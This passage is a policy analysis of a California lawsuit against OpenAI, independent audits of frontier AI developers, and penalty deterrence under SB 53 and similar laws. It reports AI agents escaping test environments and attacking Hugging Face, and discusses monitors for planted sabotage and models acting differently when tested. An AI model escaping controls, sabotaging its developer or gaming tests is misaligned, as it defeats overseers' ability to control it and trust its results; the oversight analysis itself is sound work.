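California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI disclosed very little in response to his office's subpoenas. He alleges that the company supplied "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to.

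The public has only one side's detailed account of this dispute. Bonta sued about seven weeks after serving the September subpoena, and companies often spend longer than that negotiating what they must hand over in response to a large request for internal records. OpenAI also told the state how many times it had lost control of its agents, which was a very damaging fact to disclose.

Still, conditions for an investigation were favourable. The attack was public, OpenAI had admitted its part in it, and the Attorney General has broader power to demand records than any other California official who deals with SB 53. Yet Bonta's office said in November that it still did not know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). An office that has never inspected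 a developer has no records of its own to compare with the company's answers, so it can't tell whether a few dozen messages are all there are or a careful selection. SB 53 doesn't require developers to log every loss of control, though such a log could have made an incomplete answer easier to spot.

The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research left out the first things a regulator would ask about when checking compliance with a protocol. The researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had responded. Mission Local reports that OpenAI also limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

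Bonta's lawsuit puts the dispute over documents before a judge, who can order OpenAI to produce them. The state may get its answers this way, but it had to sue before it had them.

### What changed afterwards

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

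This proposal was useful because a duty to monitor evaluations would have covered the test that went wrong, and a regulator could check whether the monitor was on. But the definition is narrow. It would leave out agents that take over only their developer's own systems, as OpenAI's did in late June, although the security requirements might cover that.

Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells systems for controlling AI, objected that such rules could create a "moat" around OpenAI by raising costs for smaller competitors. He also accepted that the protections might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). His objection is weaker as long as SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Timing was a bigger obstacle, because the legislative session ended ten days after OpenAI's request.

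Lawmakers did pass two bills on auditing before they left, and Newsom signed both on 9 September. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and, from 2029, bars anyone not on it from auditing compliance with state law. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out that neither law requires a developer to have an audit. Neither changes what a protocol must contain or the duty to follow it. OpenAI supported both, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The other new laws described in Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* mostly concern children's safety online, personal data and automated decisions about workers.

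On 18 September Newsom issued the executive order that asked for a wider definition of reportable incidents. It named the Hugging Face attack as an example of an incident the new definition should include, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Newsom also gave a group of experts two months to advise on placing verification organisations inside the laboratories, having them verify protocols and transparency reports, and requiring an emergency shutdown for frontier models. CalMatters noted that this revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024.

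The order brought forward some deadlines in the two auditing laws by about a year, but a governor can't rewrite SB 53 by executive order. The recommendations Newsom published in November, two days after Bonta sued, could change developers' duties under that law only through legislation. For now, the public depends largely on what companies choose to disclose. OpenAI adopted a policy on 16 September of erring on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Two months later, by the state's count, OpenAI had not publicly disclosed most of the incidents it had admitted to Bonta's office.

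## How can an independent auditor check a developer against its protocol?

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year, who will read records that the public never sees. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond the laws in California and New York. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would go further by having government-licensed verifiers judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are good enough.

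An auditor could check whether the protocol meets the law, whether the developer follows the protocol, or whether following it keeps the risk low. A developer can pass the first two checks and fail the third. Suppose its protocol covers all ten topics that the law requires, but treats a model as dangerous only if it can design a new virus without any human help. The developer runs the promised test on every model and files the results properly, yet it might still release a model that gives a terrorist most of the help they need.

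*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its protocol, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the protocol and its implementation are good enough. A compliance review depends mostly on the company's records. An adequacy review also requires a much harder judgement about what a model could do in the hands of people who have not tried it yet. The four schemes below cover different combinations of the two.

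| Scheme | Does the protocol meet the law? | Does the developer follow it? | Does it keep risk low? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act: yearly audit from 2028 | Yes | Yes | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill): yearly audit of large developers | No | Yes | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill): licensed verifiers for very large developers | Not directly | Yes | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice: external evaluators | No | No | In part, by testing the model |

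### The Illinois audit

The text from the Illinois General Assembly requires the auditor to check "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning the section on protocols and transparency reports. The auditor must therefore check that the protocol covers the ten topics and that the developer followed it. The section also includes the summaries of risk from internal use and the ban on misleading statements. The duties to report critical safety incidents and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor's duty to mention an unreported incident is clear only if the developer promised in its protocol to report it.

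Auditors will not need a licence, and a developer will not need the state's approval for its choice of auditor. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm that regularly brings in a few such experts would probably qualify.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee can't depend on the result. These rules exclude an auditor that owns shares in the developer or earns a bonus for a clean report. They probably don't stop a firm from selling consulting services to a developer it audits, because the act does not define "financial interest". The rules also don't limit how many years a firm can audit the same developer.

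The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work. That covers documents and probably logs, but the act does not mention interviews with staff or access to the company's systems. The developer may also forbid the auditor to copy records or take notes. Such rules address a real risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. But an auditor who has to compare hundreds of records from memory will miss things, and a company that wants a shallow audit could use the security rules to get one. The auditor's best protection is that its report must describe the methods it used and the information it reviewed.

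The lead auditor signs a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied". The report must describe and explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess in detail the developer's internal controls, the checks meant to make staff follow the protocol. The terms "substantially" and "material" leave a lot to the auditor's judgement. A company that skipped one of 40 promised tests might still pass, but the report should list the omission as a material deviation if the test was important.

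The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report, but it does not have to act on the recommendations. If the report describes a violation, the Attorney General still has to bring a case and prove it. The penalty clause applies to a developer that fails to have an audit, but no equivalent penalty applies to an auditor who does one badly.

The first audits may also cover little. The protocol and audit requirements take effect on the same day, so an auditor who began work that January would have almost no period of compliance to examine. The act requires the developer to "retain" an auditor every year but sets no deadline for the report. The first report on a full year may not appear until 2029.

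### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. The bill would create two levels of outside checking.

The lower level covers developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. That would include heavily funded start-ups with modest sales, which the state laws do not cover. These developers would need a yearly audit on nearly the same terms as in Illinois, except that the auditor would check compliance with the developer's protocol rather than the statute, and would have access to staff and systems as well as documents.

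Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifier would assess whether the company's protocol, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if it is enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

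Whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks is a strange test to give a safety verifier. Suppose a model is likely to bring $200 billion a year in benefits and has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $20 billion a year, so on a simple calculation the benefits are ten times as large, but many people would still find the risk unacceptable. The verifier would also have to estimate the benefits. Expertise in AI safety is little help with that, and the developer will offer optimistic figures.

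The procedure is better designed. The verifier would report at least every six months, whereas a yearly audit in Illinois could easily miss a model that a company releases and replaces between audits. The verifier would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to soften a finding before the government sees it. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the verifier how it will fix any problems, and the verifier would have seven days to give an opinion on whether the plan is good enough. The government would receive that opinion and a summary of the findings within 30 days of the original report. If new information undermined an earlier finding, the verifier would have seven days to report it.

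To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. It would lose the licence if models it had verified failed to meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Auditors in Illinois don't have this incentive to be strict. But the bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The sponsors may have had little choice, because few firms would accept unlimited liability for a disaster in return for an audit fee.

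#### State laws and the bill's prospects

As introduced, the bill would stop states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois Act as examples of laws the clause is meant to cover, although the word "new" leaves room to argue that existing laws would survive. States could still enforce laws that do not single out AI developers, so California's consumer protection case against OpenAI could presumably continue.

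The bill would give developers a year before they needed a federal protocol or audit, but would not delay the ban on state laws. A developer might therefore have no enforceable protocol for up to a year.

This version now seems unlikely to pass. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him, according to Politico reporting described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would override only weaker state laws and would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

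Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that Trahan had published an outline but not the full text. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January must start again, in a House that Democrats will then control. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, who was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. A privacy advocate on the same panel did not expect one either.

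If a federal audit requirement becomes law, developers may not have to pay for two audits. Illinois will let a developer follow a designated federal law instead of the state's if the federal law requires a substantially equivalent independent audit.

### Outside evaluators in Europe

The EU's Code of Practice usually requires independent testing. It also requires signatories to give outside evaluators free access to models after release, to help find risks that earlier tests missed. All these evaluators examine the model rather than the company, so they might discover that a filter is easy to bypass, but they would not normally find out whether the company had tested it every month as promised.

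The signatory itself assesses, at least once a year, whether it is following its protocol. The AI Office can demand the records behind that assessment, so a European developer may eventually face a stricter check than any auditor would make, but no outsider routinely checks compliance. Illinois has the opposite gap, since an auditor there can give a clean report on a developer whose model no outsider has tested.

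### Auditing one promise

The rewritten promise from the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is specific enough to audit. It requires a monitor that reviews every command from a model rated High before the command runs, holds flagged commands until an employee approves them, and catches at least 95 of 100 planted acts of sabotage in a test. The figures in this example are invented.

#### Turning the promise into checks

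The auditor first splits the promise into yes-or-no questions: did the monitor review every command before it ran, did an employee approve each flagged command that went ahead, and did the monitor pass its test?

Homewood and colleagues suggest also listing the controls that support each requirement. Here the controls might be that the model's account can run commands only through the monitor, that security staff get an alert if the monitor stops, and that only two named people can turn it off. The auditor then tests a random selection of the controls, because a company may have met its promise by luck, and weak controls suggest that it won't keep doing so.

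#### Listing the records that should exist

Before asking for any files, the auditor lists the records that should exist if the company followed its protocol: a list of models rated High, the time of each review and each command, the name of the employee who approved each flagged command, the results of the sabotage test, and a history of changes to the monitor's settings. An auditor who starts with the files the company supplies may not notice that some records are missing.

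The auditor next checks that the monitor's log of commands is complete by comparing it with a record that the monitor does not control. Suppose the company's computers recorded 4.2 million commands from the model over the year, but the monitor's log contains only 4 million. Either 200,000 commands ran without review or the log lost them, and the auditor has to report the discrepancy in both cases. Software can compare every entry, so the auditor does not need to sample.

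#### Sampling

A human has to judge whether an approval was genuine, and nobody is going to read all 6,000 approvals from the year. The auditor therefore picks 59 at random. If 5% of all the approvals were defective, the chance that all 59 in the sample would be sound is:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

If 5% of records were defective, the chance of finding no defects in a random sample of 59 would be just under 5%. So an auditor who finds none can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 5%. With 58 records the chance would be just over 5%, which is why auditors use 59. For other limits, dividing 3 by the highest defect rate the auditor will tolerate gives roughly the number of clean records needed. A limit of 1% takes about 300 records, and a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000.

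With a rate just below 5%, there could still be almost 300 defective approvals among the 6,000. If the auditor finds a single defect in the sample, the upper limit rises to nearly 8%, and the auditor can't then discard the sample and draw another in the hope of a clean one. To allow for one defect and still show a rate below 5%, the auditor has to plan for 93 records from the start.

The result also depends on the list being complete. Suppose there were 6,400 approvals, but the company left 400 defective ones off the list. All 59 sampled records could then be free of defects even though more than 6% of the approvals were defective, and a larger sample from the same list would not find the missing ones.

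Random samples are also poor at finding brief failures. An auditor who checked 59 random days of the year would have about a 98% chance of picking at least one affected day if engineers had turned the monitor off for three weeks, but only a 16% chance if they had turned it off for a single day. The auditor should therefore check the complete history of the monitor's settings and reserve sampling for work that software can't check.

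#### Talking to staff

An auditor might find in the records that an employee approved 200 flagged commands in an hour. Each approval has a name and a time, but an average of 18 seconds per command is rarely long enough to understand what the command would do. In an interview, the auditor could learn that the team approves everything on busy days, or that engineers have another account for urgent work.

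Homewood and colleagues point out that employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they have not raised with senior management. But employees may also keep quiet because they fear retaliation or because the value of their shares depends on the next release. The auditor should choose whom to interview, interview them without their managers present, and ask several of them the same practical question, such as what they do when the monitor blocks something they need.

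#### Repeating the test

The company's file shows that the monitor caught 98 of 100 planted acts of sabotage. The auditor's specialists write 100 new ones and run the test again, because the company may have adjusted the monitor to catch the old set.

A slightly lower score would not prove that the first result was false. A monitor that really catches 97% of such acts will score below 95 in about 8% of tests by chance. If the new score is 94, the auditor should report it and probably run more trials. A score of 70 would suggest that the original test was too easy or that the monitor has got worse.

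#### Reporting exceptions

An exception is a case where the company did not do what it promised. In a useful report, the auditor would state, for example, that one team turned the monitor off from 3 to 24 March because it slowed their work, and that 41,000 commands ran without review. The auditor would add that they found no sign of harm but could not read 2,000 of the commands because the company had deleted them. In Illinois, the auditor would then have to decide whether the company had still "substantially complied".

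### How deep an audit goes

Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence into four groups. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, show how a company says it governs itself. Procedural sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, show whether it has processes for doing so. Operational sources, such as staff interviews and watching people work, show whether those processes function in practice. Technical sources include system logs, evaluation results and the auditor's own tests.

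In the simplest version of the proposed review, an accounting firm reads only structural sources and grades each promise as written. This could confirm that a company has a safety committee, but not that the committee saw the test results before a release. The most thorough version adds specialists in the field and uses all four kinds of evidence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to make such differences in thoroughness visible. The levels range from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that should hold up even against deception.

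The Illinois Act does not specify how thorough an audit must be. One developer's auditor might spend two weeks reading policies and another's might spend three months examining logs, and both could report substantial compliance. Readers would have to compare the descriptions of the auditors' methods, parts of which the developer may redact. The FRONTIER Act would handle this better for the largest developers, because the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for assessments and verifiers would have to describe any material limits on their access.

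A deep audit before the attack on Hugging Face might have revealed that OpenAI's monitors did not cover the tests from which the agents escaped. The auditor could have found this by asking for a list of every activity the monitors did not cover. But OpenAI's protocol promised only "appropriate" mitigations, so a compliance auditor might not have known whether to call the gap a deviation.

### Who pays the auditor, and who is qualified?

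The most familiar objection to private audits is that the company chooses and pays the auditor. Homewood and colleagues warn that auditors want to keep large clients, especially in markets with few clients, and so may give overly positive reviews. Auditors of frontier developers will have very few clients, and a specialist firm with four could lose a quarter of its income by giving one a bad report. According to Keith, Utah legislators are considering how to handle this conflict as they decide whether to make audits compulsory.

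A global accounting firm has more reason than a small specialist to value its reputation over any one client, but even a large firm may hope to sell the developer other services. Illinois's ban on fees that depend on the audit's result helps only a little, since a developer can reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again. A state could go further by choosing the auditor itself and charging the developer for the work, or by requiring developers to change auditors every few years. The licensing system in the FRONTIER Act is weaker than these measures because developers would still pick their verifiers, but a verifier would at least risk its whole business by approving a dangerous model.

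Finding qualified firms will also be difficult. Homewood and colleagues compared six types of firm on five criteria, and no type scored high on all five.

| Type of firm | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Compliance reviews, handling secrets | Little knowledge of frontier AI |
| AI evaluation firms, such as METR and Apollo Research | Testing frontier models | No experience of compliance reviews |
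| Consulting firms | Risk management in many industries | Little experience of compliance reviews |
| AI audit firms | Some experience of both AI and audits | Limited security |
| Security audit firms | Technical risk, handling secrets | Little knowledge of frontier AI |
| Law firms | Investigations and interviews | Little technical knowledge |

One suggestion is to combine firms, for example by having an accounting firm lead the audit and hire an evaluation firm for the technical work. Illinois allows this, and so would the FRONTIER Act, provided the lead verifier remains responsible for the whole audit. However, the few evaluation firms already test models for the developers they would help audit, and a firm should not audit the quality of its own tests.

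The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to hire a verifier starting one year after the government had licensed one with the capacity to take them on. This avoids requiring companies to buy a service that isn't available, but the duty would never begin if no firm qualified. Illinois has a fixed date, which gives firms a better reason to start training auditors now.

### What should the auditor measure?

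Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, told the panel Keith covered that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure and against what standard. He suggested using bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. His point is fair for adequacy reviews, because no accepted standard defines how much help with a biological weapon is too much or sets how many hours of failed attacks show that a filter is strong.

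An auditor can review compliance without a separate standard by checking the developer against its own promises. If a protocol requires 30 test attempts, the auditor counts them. AI companies already use similar review methods for other purposes. Anthropic, for example, has an outside certificate for its information security.

But this makes the result depend on the wording of the protocol. A company that makes vague promises can more easily get a clean report, which readers may take as proof that the company is safer. Homewood and colleagues recommend that reviewers list every promise too vague to check. Illinois should expect its auditors to do this. If an auditor found no deviations but could not assess 20 of a company's 50 promises, a report that left out the 20 would give a very different impression from one that included them.

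Auditors will also find commitments whose meaning the company disputes. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, an auditor could have confirmed that OpenAI lacked a safeguard listed in its framework, but would then have had to decide whether the framework required it. An auditor has no special authority to settle that question, so it would be best to report the facts under both readings and leave the interpretation to the Attorney General or a court.

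### What testing a model cannot establish

An auditor will need to rely partly on model tests to judge whether a developer's safeguards keep risk low, but such tests cannot confirm every safety claim.

One successful attack on a simulated network proves that a model can carry out that attack, but even thirty failures don't rule it out, because another tester might succeed with better tools, more computing time or a cleverer prompt. A protocol can sensibly treat a model as dangerous when tests can't show otherwise, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. An auditor can check whether the company applied that rule, but this doesn't establish what the model can do.

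Even well-run tests can miss rare failures. Suppose a model completes 10,000 test tasks without trying to sabotage its developer. By the same arithmetic as for the approvals, the true rate of sabotage could be as high as about 3 in 10,000. If the model then carries out 5 million tasks a month inside the company, up to about 1,500 acts of sabotage a month would be consistent with the test result. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the testers would need about 3 million tasks without a sabotage attempt.

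Those figures also assume that the test tasks are a random sample of what the model will be given in use, which they rarely are. Attackers search for the one request that gets past a filter, so a filter that blocks 10,000 ordinary requests may still fail within hours against a determined person. A model may also behave differently if it can detect that it is being tested, in which case more runs of the same test add almost no information. The developer can also change the model, or connect it to new tools, the day after the audit ends.

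Supporters of independent verification accept that the science is immature. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by one of the people who developed the idea of independent verification organisations, argues that society relies almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose, and that the few independent laboratories are "nowhere near the science serious oversight needs". The article uses this to argue for creating verifiers, which would have the money and access to improve the methods. They may well do so, but the FRONTIER Act would require them to certify the accuracy of every report, including the first, with whatever methods they had by then.

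Auditors can rely less on tests of a model's behaviour by also checking the controls around it. For example, they can confirm that only 12 people can reach the system holding the model's weights, or that the model's commands can't run until they pass through a monitor. Neither check requires them to predict what the model will do. Auditors can also limit what they certify. They can check and sign the claim that "the model attempted no sabotage in 10,000 coding tasks with these tools", but those tests do not establish the prediction that "the model is safe for internal use".

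## Are the penalties large enough to change a developer's behaviour?

Suppose the developer whose engineers turned off its monitor for three weeks is in California, and a court finds that it broke its protocol. If the court treats the lapse as one violation, it can fine the developer at most $1 million. Fortune reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, which is roughly $1 million every ten minutes. The total fine could be much larger if the court counted each day as a separate violation. Some developers may also fear a court order or a victim's lawsuit more than any fine.

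### The maximum penalties and who can seek them

| Law | Maximum penalty | Who can seek or impose it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State Attorney General |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | State Attorney General |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
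| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | $1 million per violation, with each day a separate violation | US Attorney General, and state attorneys general who opt in |

SB 53's penalty clause, section 22757.15 of the California Business and Professions Code (2025), makes the amount "dependent upon the severity of the violation", so an ordinary breach should cost less than $1 million. The clause includes no formula for judges to calculate the amount. The *Violations* section of New York's General Business Law (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* also tie the amount to severity.

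Legislators had considered much larger sums. Amendments to SB 53 cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. New York's original limits were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster. SB 1047 would have capped its steepest penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. For a model that took $500 million of computing to train, those caps would have been $50 million and $150 million.

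The maximum European fine rises with a provider's turnover, and would be $1.5 billion for a provider with a turnover of $50 billion. But the Commission can't fine a provider just for breaking its own protocol, because the Code of Practice is voluntary. The Commission has to show that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the AI Act itself, refused a request for information or access, or ignored an order. A broken protocol would be good evidence that the provider had failed to manage its risks.

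The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act would apply its daily penalty to frontier developers of any size that broke the duties that apply to them. State attorneys general could also enforce the Act, but a federal case over the same violations would block or pause their cases. The sponsors no longer all support this text, so its figures may change.

Private parties can't collect any of these penalties, and New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations of their acts. California's act allows private lawsuits only by whistleblowers over retaliation, according to the law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

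### One violation or many?

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act each define a dozen or more terms, but "violation" is not among them, and the Illinois penalty clause does not explain how to count either. Suppose the missing monitor should have covered three models for 21 days. The maximum penalty depends on what the court counts:

| What counts as one violation | Number | California | New York or Illinois |
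|---|---|---|---|
| The whole lapse | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each model | 3 | $3 million | $7 million |
| Each day | 21 | $21 million | $61 million |
| Each model on each day | 63 | $63 million | $187 million |

The last column assumes that every violation after the first is "subsequent", even in the same lawsuit. If "subsequent" instead means after an earlier court ruling, the penalty in a developer's first case would be no higher in New York or Illinois than in California.

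A state would argue that each day without the monitor is a new violation, because the duty to comply with a protocol never stops. A developer in New York would have a good argument that the legislature would have written a daily penalty for broken protocols if it had wanted one, since it wrote one elsewhere in the same act. The General Business Law's *Large frontier developer disclosure* section (2026) sets a penalty of $1,000 "for each day" that a company fails to file its disclosure statement. Illinois law also has a daily penalty for failing to file but none for breaking a protocol.

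SB 53 contains no such contrast, and California's courts have long decided case by case how to count violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), which concerned misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge counted individual marketing communications and found about 275,000 violations of two consumer protection laws. At $1,250 each, the penalty came to $344 million, and the appeals court upheld $302 million of it.

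That case shows why the $2,500 penalties in California's suit against OpenAI could add up to a large sum. If each of the 80 or so losses of control that OpenAI has reported counted as a violation, the maximum would be about $200,000 per defendant. If each customer who received a misleading assurance about safety counted as one, a million customers would make it $2.5 billion.

The US Constitution's ban on excessive fines limits the total penalty. A court is unlikely to treat each of 41,000 commands that ran without review as a separate violation and fine the developer $41 billion, or to count a violation for every user of a chatbot whose filter was missing.

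The protocol's wording also affects how many violations are counted. A company that promises to "review every command" has arguably made a promise about each command, while a commitment to "maintain a monitoring programme" is a single promise.

The FRONTIER Act would settle whether each day of a violation counts separately, but not whether each model does. It would also leave unclear how long a violation lasts when a developer breaks a promise it had to keep at a particular time. For example, if a developer skips a test that it promised to run before release, the violation might end on release day or continue for as long as the untested model is on sale.

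### What it takes to deter a profitable breach

A company that cares only about profit will break its protocol whenever it expects to gain more than it will pay. A fine deters such a company only if:

p × F > G

Here p is the chance that the company will have to pay, F is the total fine, and G is what it gains from the breach.

Suppose a developer could release a model a week early by skipping an outside test it had promised. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $960 million a week, but most customers would have kept paying for the older model, so the developer gains only the extra revenue the new model brings in, minus running costs. If the new model raised that week's revenue by 2%, and about half of the increase were left after running costs, the gain would be about $10 million. These percentages are invented, but they show how a small advantage at this scale can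 exceed California's maximum penalty for one violation.

The chance of paying is lower than the chance that somebody notices. If the state has a 40% chance of learning about the missed test and, once it knows, a 25% chance of suing and winning, the overall chance is one in ten. The fine must then exceed:

$10 million ÷ 0.1 = $100 million

At California's cap, the company would only break even after penalties for 100 violations. In New York or Illinois, it would break even after 34 if each one after the first cost $3 million. None of the single-lapse totals in the table's California column would be enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, the violation would have to continue for more than 100 days for the penalty to be large enough. The EU's maximum of $1.5 billion would be more than enough, since even a one-in-ten chance of paying it amounts to an expected fine of $150 million. However, the Commission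 has never imposed such a fine on a model provider and would rarely have grounds to impose the maximum.

By the same formula, a one-in-ten chance of paying California's maximum penalty of $1 million for a single violation outweighs a gain of at most $100,000. Many developers pay one engineer more than that in a year.

Making the company hand over its profits only slightly reduces the fine needed to deter it. If a court took back the $10 million profit as well as imposing a fine, the fine would still have to exceed $90 million, because nine times out of ten the company would keep the money.

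Counting each day of a lapse as a separate violation also gives a company that has turned its monitor off a reason to turn it back on at once. If the whole lapse is one violation, doing so saves nothing on the fine.

No developer fits the formula exactly. Many employees will follow a legal duty without weighing it against a fine, and an executive may care more about being named in a lawsuit than about $1 million of the company's money. The calculation is most useful when a launch is late and a competitor is ahead.

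### What a developer can lose besides the fine

A court order can cost a developer more than a penalty. California is suing OpenAI for an order that would require monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If such an order delayed a release worth $10 million a week by ten weeks, the developer would lose $100 million, as much as the maximum penalties for 100 violations of SB 53. The FRONTIER Act would let the federal government and participating states seek court orders without relying on older consumer law.

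Suspending sales would cost a developer even more. The European Commission can restrict or recall a model, but the three state laws give no official that power. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $6 billion in 45 days, though an order might cover only one model or one use of it. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison. But because the power requires a finding of imminent risk, it would not deter a developer from skipping a promised test on a model that showed no sign of such risk.

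Steptoe also mentions the loss of goodwill among people who use AI. A watchdog's accusation may be enough to cause this, even without a court ruling. But losing goodwill is an unreliable penalty for this kind of breach, because few customers can tell whether a developer monitors internal tests, even if they notice when its model gives bad answers.

Large business customers have more influence. A bank or hospital might require its AI supplier to promise in the contract to comply with the law. SB 53 makes following the protocol a legal duty, so a breach could then let the customer cancel the contract or claim damages. If a listed company's shares fall after it admits that its safety statements were wrong, shareholders may sue, and a private company that makes such an admission may find it harder to raise money. These losses also depend on somebody finding the breach, since customers and investors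 can't react until they know about it.

#### The protocol as evidence in a negligence suit

A developer's largest possible cost would be damages paid to victims. The New York State Senate's text preserves "any rights or remedies under existing law", and Illinois has the same clause, so an injured person can still sue for negligence even though they can't sue for a breach of the act. They must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm.

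A broken protocol would help victims prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Suppose a developer promised to filter out requests for working attack code but switched the filter off to save money, and a criminal then used the model to shut down a hospital. The protocol would show that the company had foreseen this danger and considered the filter a sensible precaution. In California, the victims could also argue that the court should presume negligence because the company broke SB 53, a law meant to prevent this type of harm. The company would reply that its rules were stricter than reasonable care required, and that SB 53 is meant to prevent catastrophes, not an attack on one hospital.

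Causation would be harder to prove. The company could argue that the criminal would have found the code elsewhere, and New York's act expressly preserves a developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm. If the victims won, damages would depend on their losses and would not be capped at $1 million per violation.

Negligence law therefore gives a developer a strong reason to prevent serious harm, but a weak reason to keep promises that it can usually break without harming anyone. It is also least effective against the worst disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. A developer worth $100 billion would lose the same amount in a $2 trillion catastrophe as in a $100 billion one.

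### Would heavier fines make protocols emptier and reporting rarer?

Raising the caps, the simplest response to these figures, would give developers a reason to promise less, because the state laws let them decide what to promise. Suppose a developer promises 40 tests a year and expects to miss two by accident. If it has a one-in-ten chance of being fined $1 million for each missed test, it can expect to pay an average of $200,000 a year. If the fine were $100 million, that average would rise to $20 million, and the developer could avoid nearly all of it by promising two tests instead of 40.

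Judges could reduce this effect by reserving the largest fines for deliberate breaches. But a company can't be sure in advance that a judge will agree a breach was accidental, so its lawyers will plan for the maximum fine.

The effect on reporting is easier to calculate. Suppose a developer has an incident that it must report, and the report would reveal a breach of its protocol. If it reports, it pays the fine for the breach. If it hides the incident and the state finds out, it pays that fine plus another for failing to report. A purely profit-seeking company will report only if:

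B < p × (B + R)

B is the fine for the breach, R is the fine for not reporting it, and p is now the chance that the state finds out and wins its case. If p is one in ten, reporting saves the company money only if R is more than nine times B. SB 53 has the same $1 million cap for both fines, so on this calculation the company would do better financially by not reporting. Raising both caps to $100 million would not change this, because only the ratio between them matters.

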